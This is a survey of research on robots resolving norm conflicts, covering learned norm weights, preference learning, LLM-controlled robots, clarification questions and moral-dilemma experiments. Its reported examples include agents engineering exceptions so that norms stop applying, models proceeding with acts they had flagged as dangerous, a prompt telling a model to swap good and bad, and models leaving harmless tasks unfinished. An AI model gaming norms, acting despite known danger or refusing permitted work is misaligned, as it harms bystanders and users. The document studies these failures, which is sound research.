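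The value of β would matter even more for the cleaning robot. If its four weights are scaled to add up to one, human safety makes up more than 99% of the total, and the difference in cost between warning the person and vacuuming shrinks to 0.0024. With a β of 150, the Boltzmann policy would then choose the warning over vacuuming only 59% of the time, although the planner always does. The true weights would therefore be a poor fit for a demonstrator who always gave the warning.

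The algorithm also needs a list of candidate norms and, like the planner, slows down rapidly as that list grows. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider its current form impractical for real robots.

### What behaviour can and cannot reveal

In the grid test, the recovered weights differed from the true ones even when the recovered behaviour was perfect. A better algorithm could not fix this, because many sets of weights lead to the same behaviour.

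Suppose an owner steers the cleaning robot by remote control, and only two norms matter. Cleaning has weight 1, avoiding damage has an unknown weight w, and the discount factor is 0.99. One day she waits three time steps for a puddle to dry because it would damage the robot. Waiting carries a total penalty of 2.97, so w must be above 2.97. Another day she makes the robot vacuum up broken glass at once, even though this damages it and nobody uses the room. Leaving the glass there forever would have carried a penalty of 100, so w must be below 100.

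Every weight between 2.97 and 100 explains both choices perfectly, and a thousand more demonstrations with the same puddle and the same glass would not narrow the range. But the robot's behaviour in a new situation may depend on where in that range the weight lies. Waiting 20 steps for a larger spill to dry carries a penalty of 18.2, so the robot would vacuum up the spill with a weight of 10 and wait with a weight of 50. An algorithm that returns a single weight makes the robot act as if the owner had shown which she prefers, although she has never faced this choice.

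The range of w also depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.995, a permanently dirty floor carries a total penalty of 200, so w could be as high as 200. If a designer learned a weight of 150 with that factor and then planned with a factor of 0.99, the robot would leave the glass where it was, contrary to what the owner had shown it.

A norm's weight can't be learned from demonstrations in which it never conflicted with another norm. If nobody was on the phone while the owner was steering, the weight on not interrupting could be 0.01 or a million, because she didn't have to give anything up to keep quiet. For human safety, the most important norm, demonstrations usually give only a lower limit. If she accepts damage to the robot to prevent a one-in-eight chance of an injury, an injury must count at least eight times as much as the damage. The designer's weights make it count 200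 times as much, which is consistent with her choice, but so are 20 and 20,000. Careful people's demonstrations give no upper limit because they never knowingly accept an injury.

Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a robot could invent dilemmas and ask a person about them, instead of waiting for informative conflicts to come up.

### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons make this possible, since nobody has to break a glass to say which of two simulated robots handled it better. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, turn such answers into weights with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Let r(x) be a list of scores for how well behaviour x does on each norm or goal, let w be the list of weights, and let w·r(x) be the weighted total. The probability that a person prefers x to y is then

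P(x preferred to y) = exp(w·r(x)) / [exp(w·r(x)) + exp(w·r(y))]

The probability is 50% if the totals are equal and 88% if x is ahead by 2. The formula never reaches 100%, so one careless answer cannot rule out the right weights.

MORAL starts by treating all weights within certain limits as equally plausible. After each answer, it rates the weights that predicted the answer as more plausible and the others as less plausible. It picks questions that would rule out as many weights as possible, whichever answer the person gives. For the owner with the remote control, a question about the 20-step spill would be far more useful than another about a puddle.

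Comparisons can also produce a ranking instead of weights. *ScenicRules* (2026) starts with an order of driving rules and swaps their priorities wherever this improves agreement with human judgments.

Adding weighted scores rules out some compromises, however. Suppose one plan breaks norm A ten times and norm B never, a second does the reverse, and a third breaks each norm six times. Some people would choose the third because it doesn't sacrifice either norm completely. But one of the first two plans always has a lower total than the third, whatever the weights are, so a robot learning from these people's answers would never find weights that fit.

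### Norms that nobody has written down

An inverse algorithm of this kind needs a list of norms, but many norms are hard to put into words, let alone LTL. Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, learned them directly from behaviour. One neural network learns to tell human demonstrations from the agent's behaviour, while the agent learns to behave so that the network can't tell the difference. Whatever the network has learned to look for becomes a reward for acting like the demonstrators. The agent then maximises

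λ × (reward for acting like the demonstrators) + (1 − λ) × (reward for its task)

Peschl tested this in a simulated burning warehouse. The agent's task was to spend its time on one tile, which could represent fighting the fire or calling for help. Lost workers wandered the warehouse, and the agent could save them by moving onto their positions within 100 time steps. In ten demonstrations, people headed for the workers and mostly ignored the tile. With λ at 0.1, the agent learned to save workers and still spend time on its task, although nobody had written a rule about saving anyone.

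But Peschl still set λ by hand, so the weight was still arbitrary. MORAL solves this by learning the weights from comparisons. Its first test put six lost people and a fire extinguisher on a six-by-six grid. The agent learned to help from 50 demonstrations, and then received answers to up to 25 comparisons. The answers always favoured the behaviour that saved more people or, in a tie, the one that spent more time at the extinguisher. After 10 comparisons the agent consistently saved everyone, but it spent less time at the extinguisher than it could have. After 25 it closely matched the preferences, so in this small world weights could imitate a fixed ranking.

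The second test was a larger grid with parcels to deliver, people to help, tiles to clean and vases to avoid, and too little time for everything. The agent learned different mixtures of these activities depending on the answers it received. MORAL can also learn a separate reward from each of several demonstrators and then weigh the rewards against each other, which might suit a household whose members disagree. But programs supplied the demonstrations and answers in both tests, so the tests don't show how many comparisons real people would have to make.

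The reward is also inside a neural network, where no one can read it as a norm. Malle and colleagues object that a robot that only imitates people cannot tell that two norms conflict, and their objection applies here. Peschl assumes that the demonstrated norms are consistent. If the demonstrators were making a compromise, as Kasenberg warns they may have been, the network will learn the compromise as a norm, and the robot may repeat it when no compromise is necessary.

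### Agents that make a norm stop applying

A trained agent may not respect norms even when they are kept explicit. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, compares a learning agent to Pinocchio, who does whatever brings a reward and needs Jiminy Cricket as his conscience. In Alcaraz's system, software advisors serve as the conscience. They represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the law, and exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. Another program extracts possible exceptions to the norms from data.

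While testing the system, Alcaraz noticed that an agent may deliberately bring about an exception so that it no longer has to follow a norm, and calls this norm avoidance. Some people did the same during the COVID-19 lockdowns by adopting dogs, partly because dog owners were allowed to go outside.

In one of Alcaraz's examples, a driverless tram must keep to the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. It earns more by carrying more passengers, so it waits at a stop until it is late and then speeds. In a version of *Pac-Man*, the player must not eat ghosts but may eat an orange ghost in self-defence when next to it. Since eating ghosts earns points, the player has a reason to move next to orange ghosts. A robot that earned rewards for vacuuming and was allowed to vacuum during phone calls only if there was broken glass would have a reason to knock a glass off the table.

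In none of these cases does the agent break a rule as written, so giving the norm a higher weight would not help. Alcaraz instead has the agent learn whether it is responsible for the exception. It is responsible if it took an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. The simplest of three proposed methods then ranks the agent's aims as follows:

1. Commit as few violations as possible.
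2. Avoid acting against norms for whose exceptions the agent itself is responsible.
3. Earn as much reward as possible.

The second method adds two aims before the last: reaching the agent's goals, and taking the most compliant route to them. This matters when the agent didn't cause the exception. If an obstacle blocks the road, a car may be allowed to drive on the pavement, but it should take another street if there is one. The third method also allows exceptions that arise while the agent pursues a legitimate goal. For example, a household that uses less than its share of a common energy supply to help its neighbours might be entitled to buy extra energy from the national grid.

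Alcaraz compared the methods on six small examples. An agent that only maximised its reward behaved correctly in one example, and the three methods did so in four, five and all six. Alcaraz also wrote the examples and decided what was correct, and none of the examples involves chance, so these results mainly show that the methods do what Alcaraz intended.

Alcaraz expects agents that learn from demonstrations not to have the problem, as long as the demonstrators themselves don't avoid norms. This is plausible for situations like the demonstrated ones. Learning from comparisons is riskier, since someone who watches a short clip of a late tram speeding may well approve of it without knowing that the tram made itself late.

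### Robots controlled by language models

When a vision-language model controls a robot, the robot has no list of weights for its norms. How much each norm counts depends on the model's training and on any written rules in its prompt. A robot constitution is a set of such rules in ordinary language, which the designer puts at the start of the prompt.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had models write constitutions from hospital injury reports and from photographs of homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous change to a photograph, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and another edited the picture. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules to prevent the bad ones. The researchers also had a model look for cases in which a rule would go wrong and amend the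 rule. For one constitution, this raised agreement between the robot's model and human judgments from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%. The researchers don't recommend a universal constitution, because laws and customs differ.

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) built *SciFi-Benchmark* from science fiction. They used a model to recall important decisions by robots and computers in 824 films, series, novels and science books, and to suggest alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 answers, and more than 13,000 rules. Three people then judged 264 answers to 51 of the questions, and all three agreed on 189 of the answers. The decisions in the original stories matched the human verdicts only 21.2% of the time.

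The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge the same answers under 182 different constitutions. They also repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to swap good and bad, to find out whether written rules could protect a robot whose model had been compromised. Some of the results were:

| Rules in the prompt | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
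| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's three laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended once by a model | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 rules from science fiction, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Under the normal prompt, the choice of constitution made little difference. One answer is worth about half a percentage point, and the best of 182 constitutions will score well partly by luck. The gain over having no rules is also uncertain, because the model without rules had to judge whether an answer was desirable, while the others only had to judge whether it violated the constitution. Longer constitutions helped more when the model was told to swap good and bad, probably because a specific rule leaves less room for interpretation. But the 128 amended rules run to more than 300,000 characters, which few owners would read.

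The bigger problem for norm conflicts is that these figures cover only answers on which all three people agreed, which leaves out most real dilemmas. The researchers also ran what they describe as a harder test, scoring the models on nearly all the answers and counting any verdict that at least two people shared. On the unanimous answers, a model can score 95.8% by recognising clearly terrible ideas, such as launching a nuclear strike, even if it cannot judge sensibly whether to interrupt a phone call.

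Some of the constitutions do address priorities. To build them, a model reviewed candidate rules one at a time, rejected those with ethical problems, and kept the more important of any two that overlapped. It then sorted the remaining rules by importance. But the model compared rules in pairs, so its judgments may be inconsistent, and a robot given rules in order won't necessarily apply them as a fixed ranking. In Han and colleagues' household scenes, models often failed to follow even a single stated priority when it conflicted with their usual one.

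Experiments suggest that a model's judgments in text poorly predict what it does when controlling a robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models five harmful tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. On a physical robot, six models refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they specified the position of the robot's grippers. Three of them also controlled its joints directly, and refused in 41% of 252 such trials.

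*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven tasks in which an innocent request conflicts with a danger in the scene. In one task, the robot has to clear a knife off a board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. The models chose the harmful action in 14% of cases when they answered questions about an imaginary robot, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. The whole increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download. One of these, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%.

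Weights can't explain all of these failures. Sun and colleagues found that the models' most common error was misidentifying the object, and a robot that doesn't detect a danger has no conflict to resolve. But in 73% of Alt's harmful cases, the model had pointed out the danger before it acted. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, decided to pour it anyway and mention this in its report afterwards, and did so. Alt concludes that the open-weight models give fixed priority to following instructions. The two GPT models seem to do the opposite in some scenes. They caused harm in at most 10% of cases, but left 19% to 28% of harmless tasks unfinished.

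Written rules can help robots as well as chatbots. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that six models caused or risked harm in 9% to 77% of runs, and rarely planned for safety without an explicit policy. The researchers then gave the models a written safety policy and added a second model that checked tasks and actions against it. In simulation, this cut GPT-6 Astra's harm rate from 11.2% to zero. Gemini 4 Argon's fell only from 9.1% to 5.8%, partly because that model sometimes ignored the policy. Because the researchers introduced the policy and the checks together, the effect of the policy alone is unclear.

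### Protecting safety from what the robot learns

The most obvious objection to learning weights from people is that people make mistakes. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for occasional mistakes, but Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm is more sensitive to them. It treats an action as permissible if the demonstrator took it even once, and gives it the same probability as one they took a hundred times in the same state. If an owner once drove the robot through broken glass by accident, that mistake would have a lasting effect on the robot's weights.

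Another objection is that habits are not norms. A family that leaves the dishes until morning behaves the same way whether they think this is fine or feel bad about it every evening. Giving the robot an explicit list of norms prevents it from inventing a norm in favour of dirty dishes, but it may still conclude that cleanliness hardly matters to them. Comparisons are better in this respect, since people can endorse a standard that they don't live up to.

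The most serious objection is that learned weights let a robot trade safety for other goals. If enough users prefer a robot that hurries, it will learn to accept more risk. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, point out that most methods assume users prefer safe behaviour, an assumption that could be fatal if users can't judge what is safe. In their method, a designer first writes the requirements as a formula. Each behaviour gets a positive score if it satisfies the formula and a negative one if it violates it. The learned weights multiply parts of this score, but they are always positive, so they can't change its sign. A behaviour that satisfies the formula therefore always scores higher than one that violates it, whatever the users preferred.

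Karagulle and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot that had to visit one of two areas, continue to a third, and stay out of a forbidden zone. They gave it five comparisons between routes. Reversing one of the five answers led to a different route, so the robot could adapt to its users within the limits of the formula.

But the guarantee does not hold when norms conflict. If no available behaviour satisfies the formula, all the scores are negative, and the learned weights determine which violation the robot prefers. The guarantee would therefore not protect a designer who put all four of the cleaning robot's norms into the formula in the broken-glass case.

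A better solution is to fix the most important priorities by hand and learn only the rest. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes this for rulebooks: a basic order that is similar across many countries stays fixed, and studies or local data supply the missing priorities. For the cleaning robot, human safety would come first, with a threshold for acceptable risk, and the robot would learn from the owner's choices how to weigh damage, interruptions and dirt. This division also suits the available data, since owners make choices about dirt and interruptions every day but rarely have to choose between injuries.

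Designers would still have to decide which norms to protect, and the boundary is not always clear. Cleaning is usually a matter of taste, but oil on the kitchen floor makes it a matter of safety. An owner who has taught the robot that mess can wait has probably not thought about oil, so the safety norm has to cover slipping as well as cuts.

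## When and how a robot should ask a person

If a robot doesn't know what its owner would want done about oil on the kitchen floor, it can ask her. Asking is often better than guessing, but it takes her time, and someone may slip before she answers.

The robot should ask if the expected violation that an answer would prevent outweighs the burden of asking and waiting. Decision theorists call the benefit of an answer its value of information.

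### What an answer is worth

Suppose two norms conflict and the robot is 70% sure which of them ranks higher. Following the wrong one does 10 units of harm, and asking the owner does 2 because it takes up their attention. If the robot acts on its best guess, it has a 30% chance of being wrong, so the expected harm is 3. A correct answer would prevent the mistake, and asking does less harm than guessing, so the robot should ask. If it is more than 80% sure, guessing does less expected harm than asking and it should act. At 85%, for example, the expected harm of guessing is 1.5.

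Now add a hazard that costs 0.5 for every time step until the robot acts, whichever norm it follows. At 70%, asking still pays if the answer takes one step, since the total is 2.5. If the answer takes three steps, the total is 3.5, and the robot does better to act on its guess. In symbols, let p be the robot's confidence in its best guess, L the cost of a mistake, c the cost of the question, h the cost of the hazard per step and n the number of steps until the answer. The robot should ask if

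(1 − p) × L > c + h × n

This assumes the owner always answers correctly. If a hurried owner is right only 90% of the time, mistakes still cost 1 on average. Even without a hazard, asking then costs 3, the same as guessing.

A robot should also ask a question only if the answer could affect its beliefs, its permissions, or the value of its actions. Otherwise, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out, the question has no positive information value. The cleaning robot should warn the person on the phone about the glass without first asking "May I interrupt you?", because the question would already interrupt the call.

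Once the robot has interrupted, it can ask a more useful question, such as whether to vacuum up the glass despite the damage. Suppose the robot thinks the owner's weight on damage is equally likely to be 60 or 200. Leaving the glass there forever has a penalty of 100, while vacuuming has an average penalty of 130, so without an answer the robot would leave the glass. With an answer, it would vacuum if the weight is 60 and leave the glass if it is 200, for an average penalty of 80. The answer therefore reduces the average penalty by 20, which is four times the weight of an interruption.

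*Act or Clarify?* (2026) similarly proposes that people ask clarifying questions when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve if they knew everything relevant.

### Asking as one action among others

A planner can treat asking a question as an action, like vacuuming or docking. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, do this with a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The hidden part of the state includes what people value, and an answer is an observation that reveals some of it.

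Their first example is a deliberately absurd problem called Cake or Death. An agent assigns equal probability to baking cakes being ethical and to killing people being ethical. Baking a cake is worth 1 if baking is right, killing three people is worth 3 if killing is right, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. Baking therefore has an expected value of 0.5 and killing 1.5, so an agent that couldn't ask would kill three people. Asking carries no penalty here and has an expected value of 2.

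Stuart Armstrong, who invented the problem, had shown that some agents would avoid asking. If an agent's goal changes with its beliefs, it may prefer to stay ignorant and keep a goal that is easy to achieve. In Abel and colleagues' model, the goal is fixed but the agent is unsure what it is, so staying ignorant doesn't make the goal easier to achieve.

In their second example, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. If there is a fire, the short route has a 70% chance of destroying the robot. The long route is safe for the robot, but the object has a 5% chance of burning in the meantime. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot, and asking carries a penalty of 0.5.

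Abel and colleagues conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask. At even odds and without discounting, their printed values narrowly favor the long route, which is worth 5.7 against 5.6 for asking. However, their figure for the long route appears to leave out the penalty of 10 for losing the object. With the penalty included, the long route is worth 5.2 and asking 5.35, so the robot should ask. This difference of 0.15 is much smaller than the uncertainty in choosing such numbers.

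The model also limits what the agent will do to gather information. Abel and colleagues note that the agent would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical.

Solving these models exactly takes too much computation for realistic problems, so recent methods look only a step or two ahead and use a language model to estimate the quantities involved. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the language model lists what the user might want and estimates how likely each possibility is. It then generates possible answers to a question and estimates how much each would improve the final decision. The agent asks the best question if its expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts.

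Dong and colleagues compared their agent with agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. In a game that mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing an illness, worth 10, their agent scored 14.14 and the best threshold agent scored 11.49. Their agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of the 20 conditions tested. A single threshold does badly when the stakes vary because it makes the agent equally cautious about guessing the animal and diagnosing the illness.

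People can also correct a robot after it has acted. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that considers this when deciding whether to ask, and often doesn't ask when corrections take little effort. In a household planning test without such corrections, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. A language model simulated the users, so the test provides little evidence of how much real people mind the questions.

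This suggests that a home robot should ask mainly about actions that are hard to undo. If it lays the table with the wrong plates, someone can tell it to change them.

### Asking when several options remain plausible

Calculating the value of an answer requires a cost for every mistake, which designers often don't have. A robot can instead ask whenever it cannot narrow its options down to one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo that works as follows:

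1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not on the list.
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
3. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that tests the model on examples with known answers. For a target success rate of 85%, the researchers set the threshold so that the right option reaches it in slightly more than 85% of about 400 examples. The robot then meets the target in new situations of the same kind, even if the model's confidence is unreliable. With a worse model, more options reach the threshold, so the robot asks more often.

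Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two physical robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's tastes but knew only some of them. The other worked in an office kitchen, where it was given instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there was both a plastic bowl and a metal one.

| Task | Success without asking | Success with KnowNo | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
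| Sorting food | 38% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of runs |
| Kitchen | 51% | 76% | 67% of tasks |

Asking helped a great deal, but a robot that needs an answer in 92% of its runs can hardly work while its owner is out. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot would probably ask fewer questions on an ordinary day.

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, reduced the number of questions by training the model to leave fewer options open. They used a small language model that moved a simulated robot around a grid of keys, balls and boxes. Before training, it left all six possible actions open at every step, so it always asked. The table gives the share of steps at which it asked after ordinary training and after theirs:

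| Target success rate | Ordinary training | Training to ask less |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% |

At the 95% target, the robot finished about half of its missions without asking anything. The advantage of the special training nearly disappeared at 96%, and safety norms would require an even higher target.

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever option the person chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its robot arm predicts the results of ten possible movements, and a vision-language model compares them with the instruction. If several results seem to fit, the robot asks what the person meant. If none fits, it asks the person to take over the controls and learns from what they do.

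When a robot arm that could ask questions had to put a cup into one of two bins, people had to step in for 6% of the time steps, counting each question as one step. The figure was 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% when the robot called for help whenever its own control programs disagreed. Clarifying questions raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by a further 15%.

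In the broken glass example, the robot's problem may be an inability rather than an unclear instruction. A cleaning robot that can't pick up the glass without damage may already have its owner's ranking of the norms but lack a dustpan. Instead of asking which norm to break, it could ask her to sweep up the glass, which would end the conflict.

Other research covers models that turn camera images directly into movements. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses signs of uncertainty in the model's output for each movement to decide when the robot should ask for help. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the uncertainty threshold according to whether the whole task succeeds, because one doubtful movement can ruin the rest of the task.

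In a norm conflict, a robot needs to consider how much harm a mistake could do as well as how uncertain it is. Under a fixed threshold, a robot that is 80% sure which soda its owner wants asks just as readily as one that is 80% sure which cupboard is out of a toddler's reach. A robot also never asks when its model is certain about a harmful action, because the model leaves only one option open. In Alt's experiments, models often pointed out a danger and then went ahead anyway. Calibration can correct this overconfidence only if the examples include such conflicts, with a person's verdict on each.

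### Questions that weaken a norm

People also infer from a robot's question what it is willing to do. If someone orders a robot to punch "the student" and it asks whether they mean Alice or Bob, it seems willing to punch one of them. If it then refuses to punch Alice, it still hasn't ruled out punching Bob. Robots have behaved this way because their language software asks about an ambiguous word as soon as it finds one, before anything checks whether the order is moral.

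Jackson and Williams tested the effect of such questions on 58 people in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019). The participants first watched a video in which a humanoid robot called Pepper told a man that an experiment had been running all night on one of two computers. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it.

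In a second video, half the participants saw the man tell the robot to knock over "the computer" and the robot ask whether he meant the one on the left or the right. The other half saw the same exchange with "inspect" instead of "knock over". All then answered the two questions again.

Both ratings rose more among those who had seen the improper order, by about one standard deviation (plausible range roughly 0.5 to 1.6), which is a large effect. The Bayes factors were 331 for the robot's supposed view and 310 for the participants' own, so the results were over 300 times as likely if there was a real difference as if there was none. The question apparently changed people's views of the norm as well as of the robot.

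However, the man's order might have had this effect on its own, whatever the robot replied. The next experiment largely removes this doubt. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, changed the software so that the robot simulates every possible meaning of an order before it replies. It drops the meanings that would require something forbidden or impossible, and then does one of the following:

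- If several meanings are left, it asks about those only.
- If one is left, it announces that it assumes this one and starts work.
- If none is left, it explains why it can't do any of them.

For example, if a robot may carry a plastic vase but not a fragile one, and somebody asks for "the vase", it fetches the plastic one and explains why it can't get the other. This saves time, although the person may have wanted the fragile vase. Jackson and Williams suggest that the robot should ask for confirmation when a wrong assumption would have serious consequences.

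In one experiment, 80 people watched a video in which a man alone in an office tells the robot Pepper to steal "the cash box". In one version, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it replies that it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal thought the theft less permissible than those who saw the question did (Bayes factor 18.7), and were much surer that the robot would think so too (Bayes factor 12,924). They also found the robot's reply more appropriate and the robot more intelligent.

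Both groups heard the same order, so the difference must come from the reply. But nobody rated the theft before the video, so the refusal may have strengthened the norm or just avoided weakening it. Both experiments measured opinions about a filmed conversation, so it remains unknown whether people would act differently after talking to such a robot.

The remedy needs to change for norm conflicts because it drops every option that breaks a norm, and in a conflict every option does. The robot would explain why it can neither vacuum up the glass nor leave it there, and then do nothing. It should instead state the drawback of each option, for example by saying, "I can vacuum up the glass, which will damage me, or leave it for you to sweep up. Which do you prefer?" An option offered in a question sounds acceptable, so the robot should leave out any that it would refuse to carry out.

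The listener also has to understand which object the robot means. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes an earlier method by Stefanie Tellex and colleagues in which a robot picks the words most likely to get the listener to take the correct action. If there are two glasses in the room, "the broken glass by the sofa" is better than "the glass". The method doesn't account for differences in what listeners know, even though a guest may need more detail than the owner.

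### Whom to ask

When people disagree, whom the robot asks may decide the outcome. Abel and colleagues leave this problem open but mention two solutions. One person could be responsible for teaching the robot and for its actions, or the robot could learn everyone's preferences and maximise some combination of them. The first is simple, but it lets an owner decide whether a robot may disturb her flatmate's phone calls. The second requires a way to compare one person's annoyance with another's.

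Asking whoever would bear the consequences seems more sensible. The person on the phone can decide whether an interruption matters, even if they are a guest, but the owner should decide whether to damage the robot. Neither should be able to accept a risk of injury on behalf of a child who may walk in barefoot.

Sometimes the robot has to speak to both sides of a conflict. In *LUDIUS*, one person asks for the scissors and another picks up the only pair just before the robot does. The robot passes if it mentions the first person's request and proposes a compromise, an order of turns or a refusal. It fails if it simply carries out one side's wish. The benchmark also separates personal preferences from household rules, which apply to everyone who meets their conditions, so a robot shouldn't let one resident waive a household rule just because that resident is nearby.

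*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) has users give reasons as well as preferences. The system detects a conflict when, for instance, one user wants an option that another dislikes. It then builds a network of the arguments for and against each option and chooses based on how strong the arguments are. This could reveal that two people object to evening vacuuming for different reasons, and that starting in another room would resolve one of the objections. It could also favour whoever argues best, which would probably put young children at a disadvantage in a family.

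### What the robot does while it waits

Many robots stop when they are unsure, but stopping isn't always safe. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion.

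Each request may have been reasonable by itself, but the cars shared a limited number of helpers, so every request delayed the answers to the others. In Fortune (2025), the safety expert Philip Koopman called the result an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, because the company couldn't serve so many cars at once. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some of the cars were blocking each other, so helpers who deal with each car separately might not be able to clear the jam.

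Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. An emergency can therefore produce more questions and cut robots off from the people who answer them. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, and Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the company then planned an update to let them cross dark junctions "more decisively". Under the rule, the cars should have asked only at a higher level of doubt, because waiting had become more harmful.

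A home robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. It should remove whatever part of the danger it easily can before it asks about anything else. With Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights, a single step in which the person might walk into the glass unwarned carries a penalty of about 5,000, which outweighs the value of any answer about scratches on the robot. Once the robot has warned the person, it can wait for a decision about the vacuuming.

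A robot can also do other work while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents with several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent can search for missing information itself, which leaves the person free to help with other tasks, or it can ask and keep working until the answer comes. A cleaning robot could vacuum the other room, unless it needs to stay by the glass to warn people who come in.

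The robot also needs a rule for when to stop waiting for an answer. In the hazard example, the penalty for asking no longer affects the decision once the robot has asked. Waiting another step adds a penalty of 0.5, while an answer would avoid the expected penalty of 3 for a wrong guess. The robot should therefore wait only while the chance of an answer in the next step is above one in six. Someone who hasn't replied for several minutes has probably left the room or not heard, so the robot should act on its best guess and report what it did.

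### Whether one answer should become a rule

An answer is more useful if the robot can apply it again. In the first example, at 85% confidence, guessing is better if the conflict comes up only once, because a guess carries a penalty of 1.5 and a question carries a penalty of 2. If the same conflict will come up twice, asking once is better, because two guesses carry a total penalty of 3. Remembering answers also helps the robot avoid asking too many questions, which people are likely to stop reading carefully.

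It is hard to tell whether a later conflict is really the same as an earlier one. In *COMMET* (2025), a home robot meets obstacles such as a person occupying the space it needs, and a language model predicts which solution the user would choose. The model receives five of that user's earlier choices, each with a picture and a description of the situation, and a reminder that preferences may vary with the context. It uses these choices as evidence about the next case rather than as rules.

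That seems right for most answers. Someone who lets the robot interrupt her call with her sister hasn't agreed to interruptions during a job interview. The robot could store each answer with the circumstances and ask again when something important has changed, such as who is on the phone or how dangerous the spill is. It could also ask "Just this once, or always?" and treat "always" as a new instruction that the owner can change later.

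## What people expect of robots in moral dilemmas

A robot's owner can answer a limited number of questions, and none in the second before an accident. A designer could instead ask many people beforehand and build their answers into the robot. Since 2015, psychologists have run dozens of experiments that seem useful for this, most of them about situations in which somebody dies whatever the robot does.

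In some experiments, researchers ask participants what an agent should do, or whether a certain act would be permissible. In others, they tell participants what the agent did and ask whether it was morally wrong, or how much blame the agent deserves, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers to these questions can differ. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, cite the philosopher Byron Williston, who argues that people in a dilemma may act wrongly and still not deserve blame. A designer who has to rank two norms needs to know what people think the robot should do. Blame judgments are more useful for predicting complaints and lawsuits.

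### A runaway train in a coal mine

The best-known experiments adapt the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) sets the problem in a coal mine. Four miners are in a train that has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. Depending on the version, a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" can switch the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner who is wearing a headset and can't hear it coming.

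Two experiments had 316 participants in total. In the second, 49% of participants thought it was wrong of the repairman to switch the train, and 15% thought it was wrong of him not to. The figures for the robot were 13% and 30%. On average, participants gave the repairman 60 points of blame for switching the train and 12 for doing nothing, and gave the robot 40 and 29. The claimed asymmetry is that people blame a human much more for acting than for not acting, but blame a robot about equally for both, or more for not acting.

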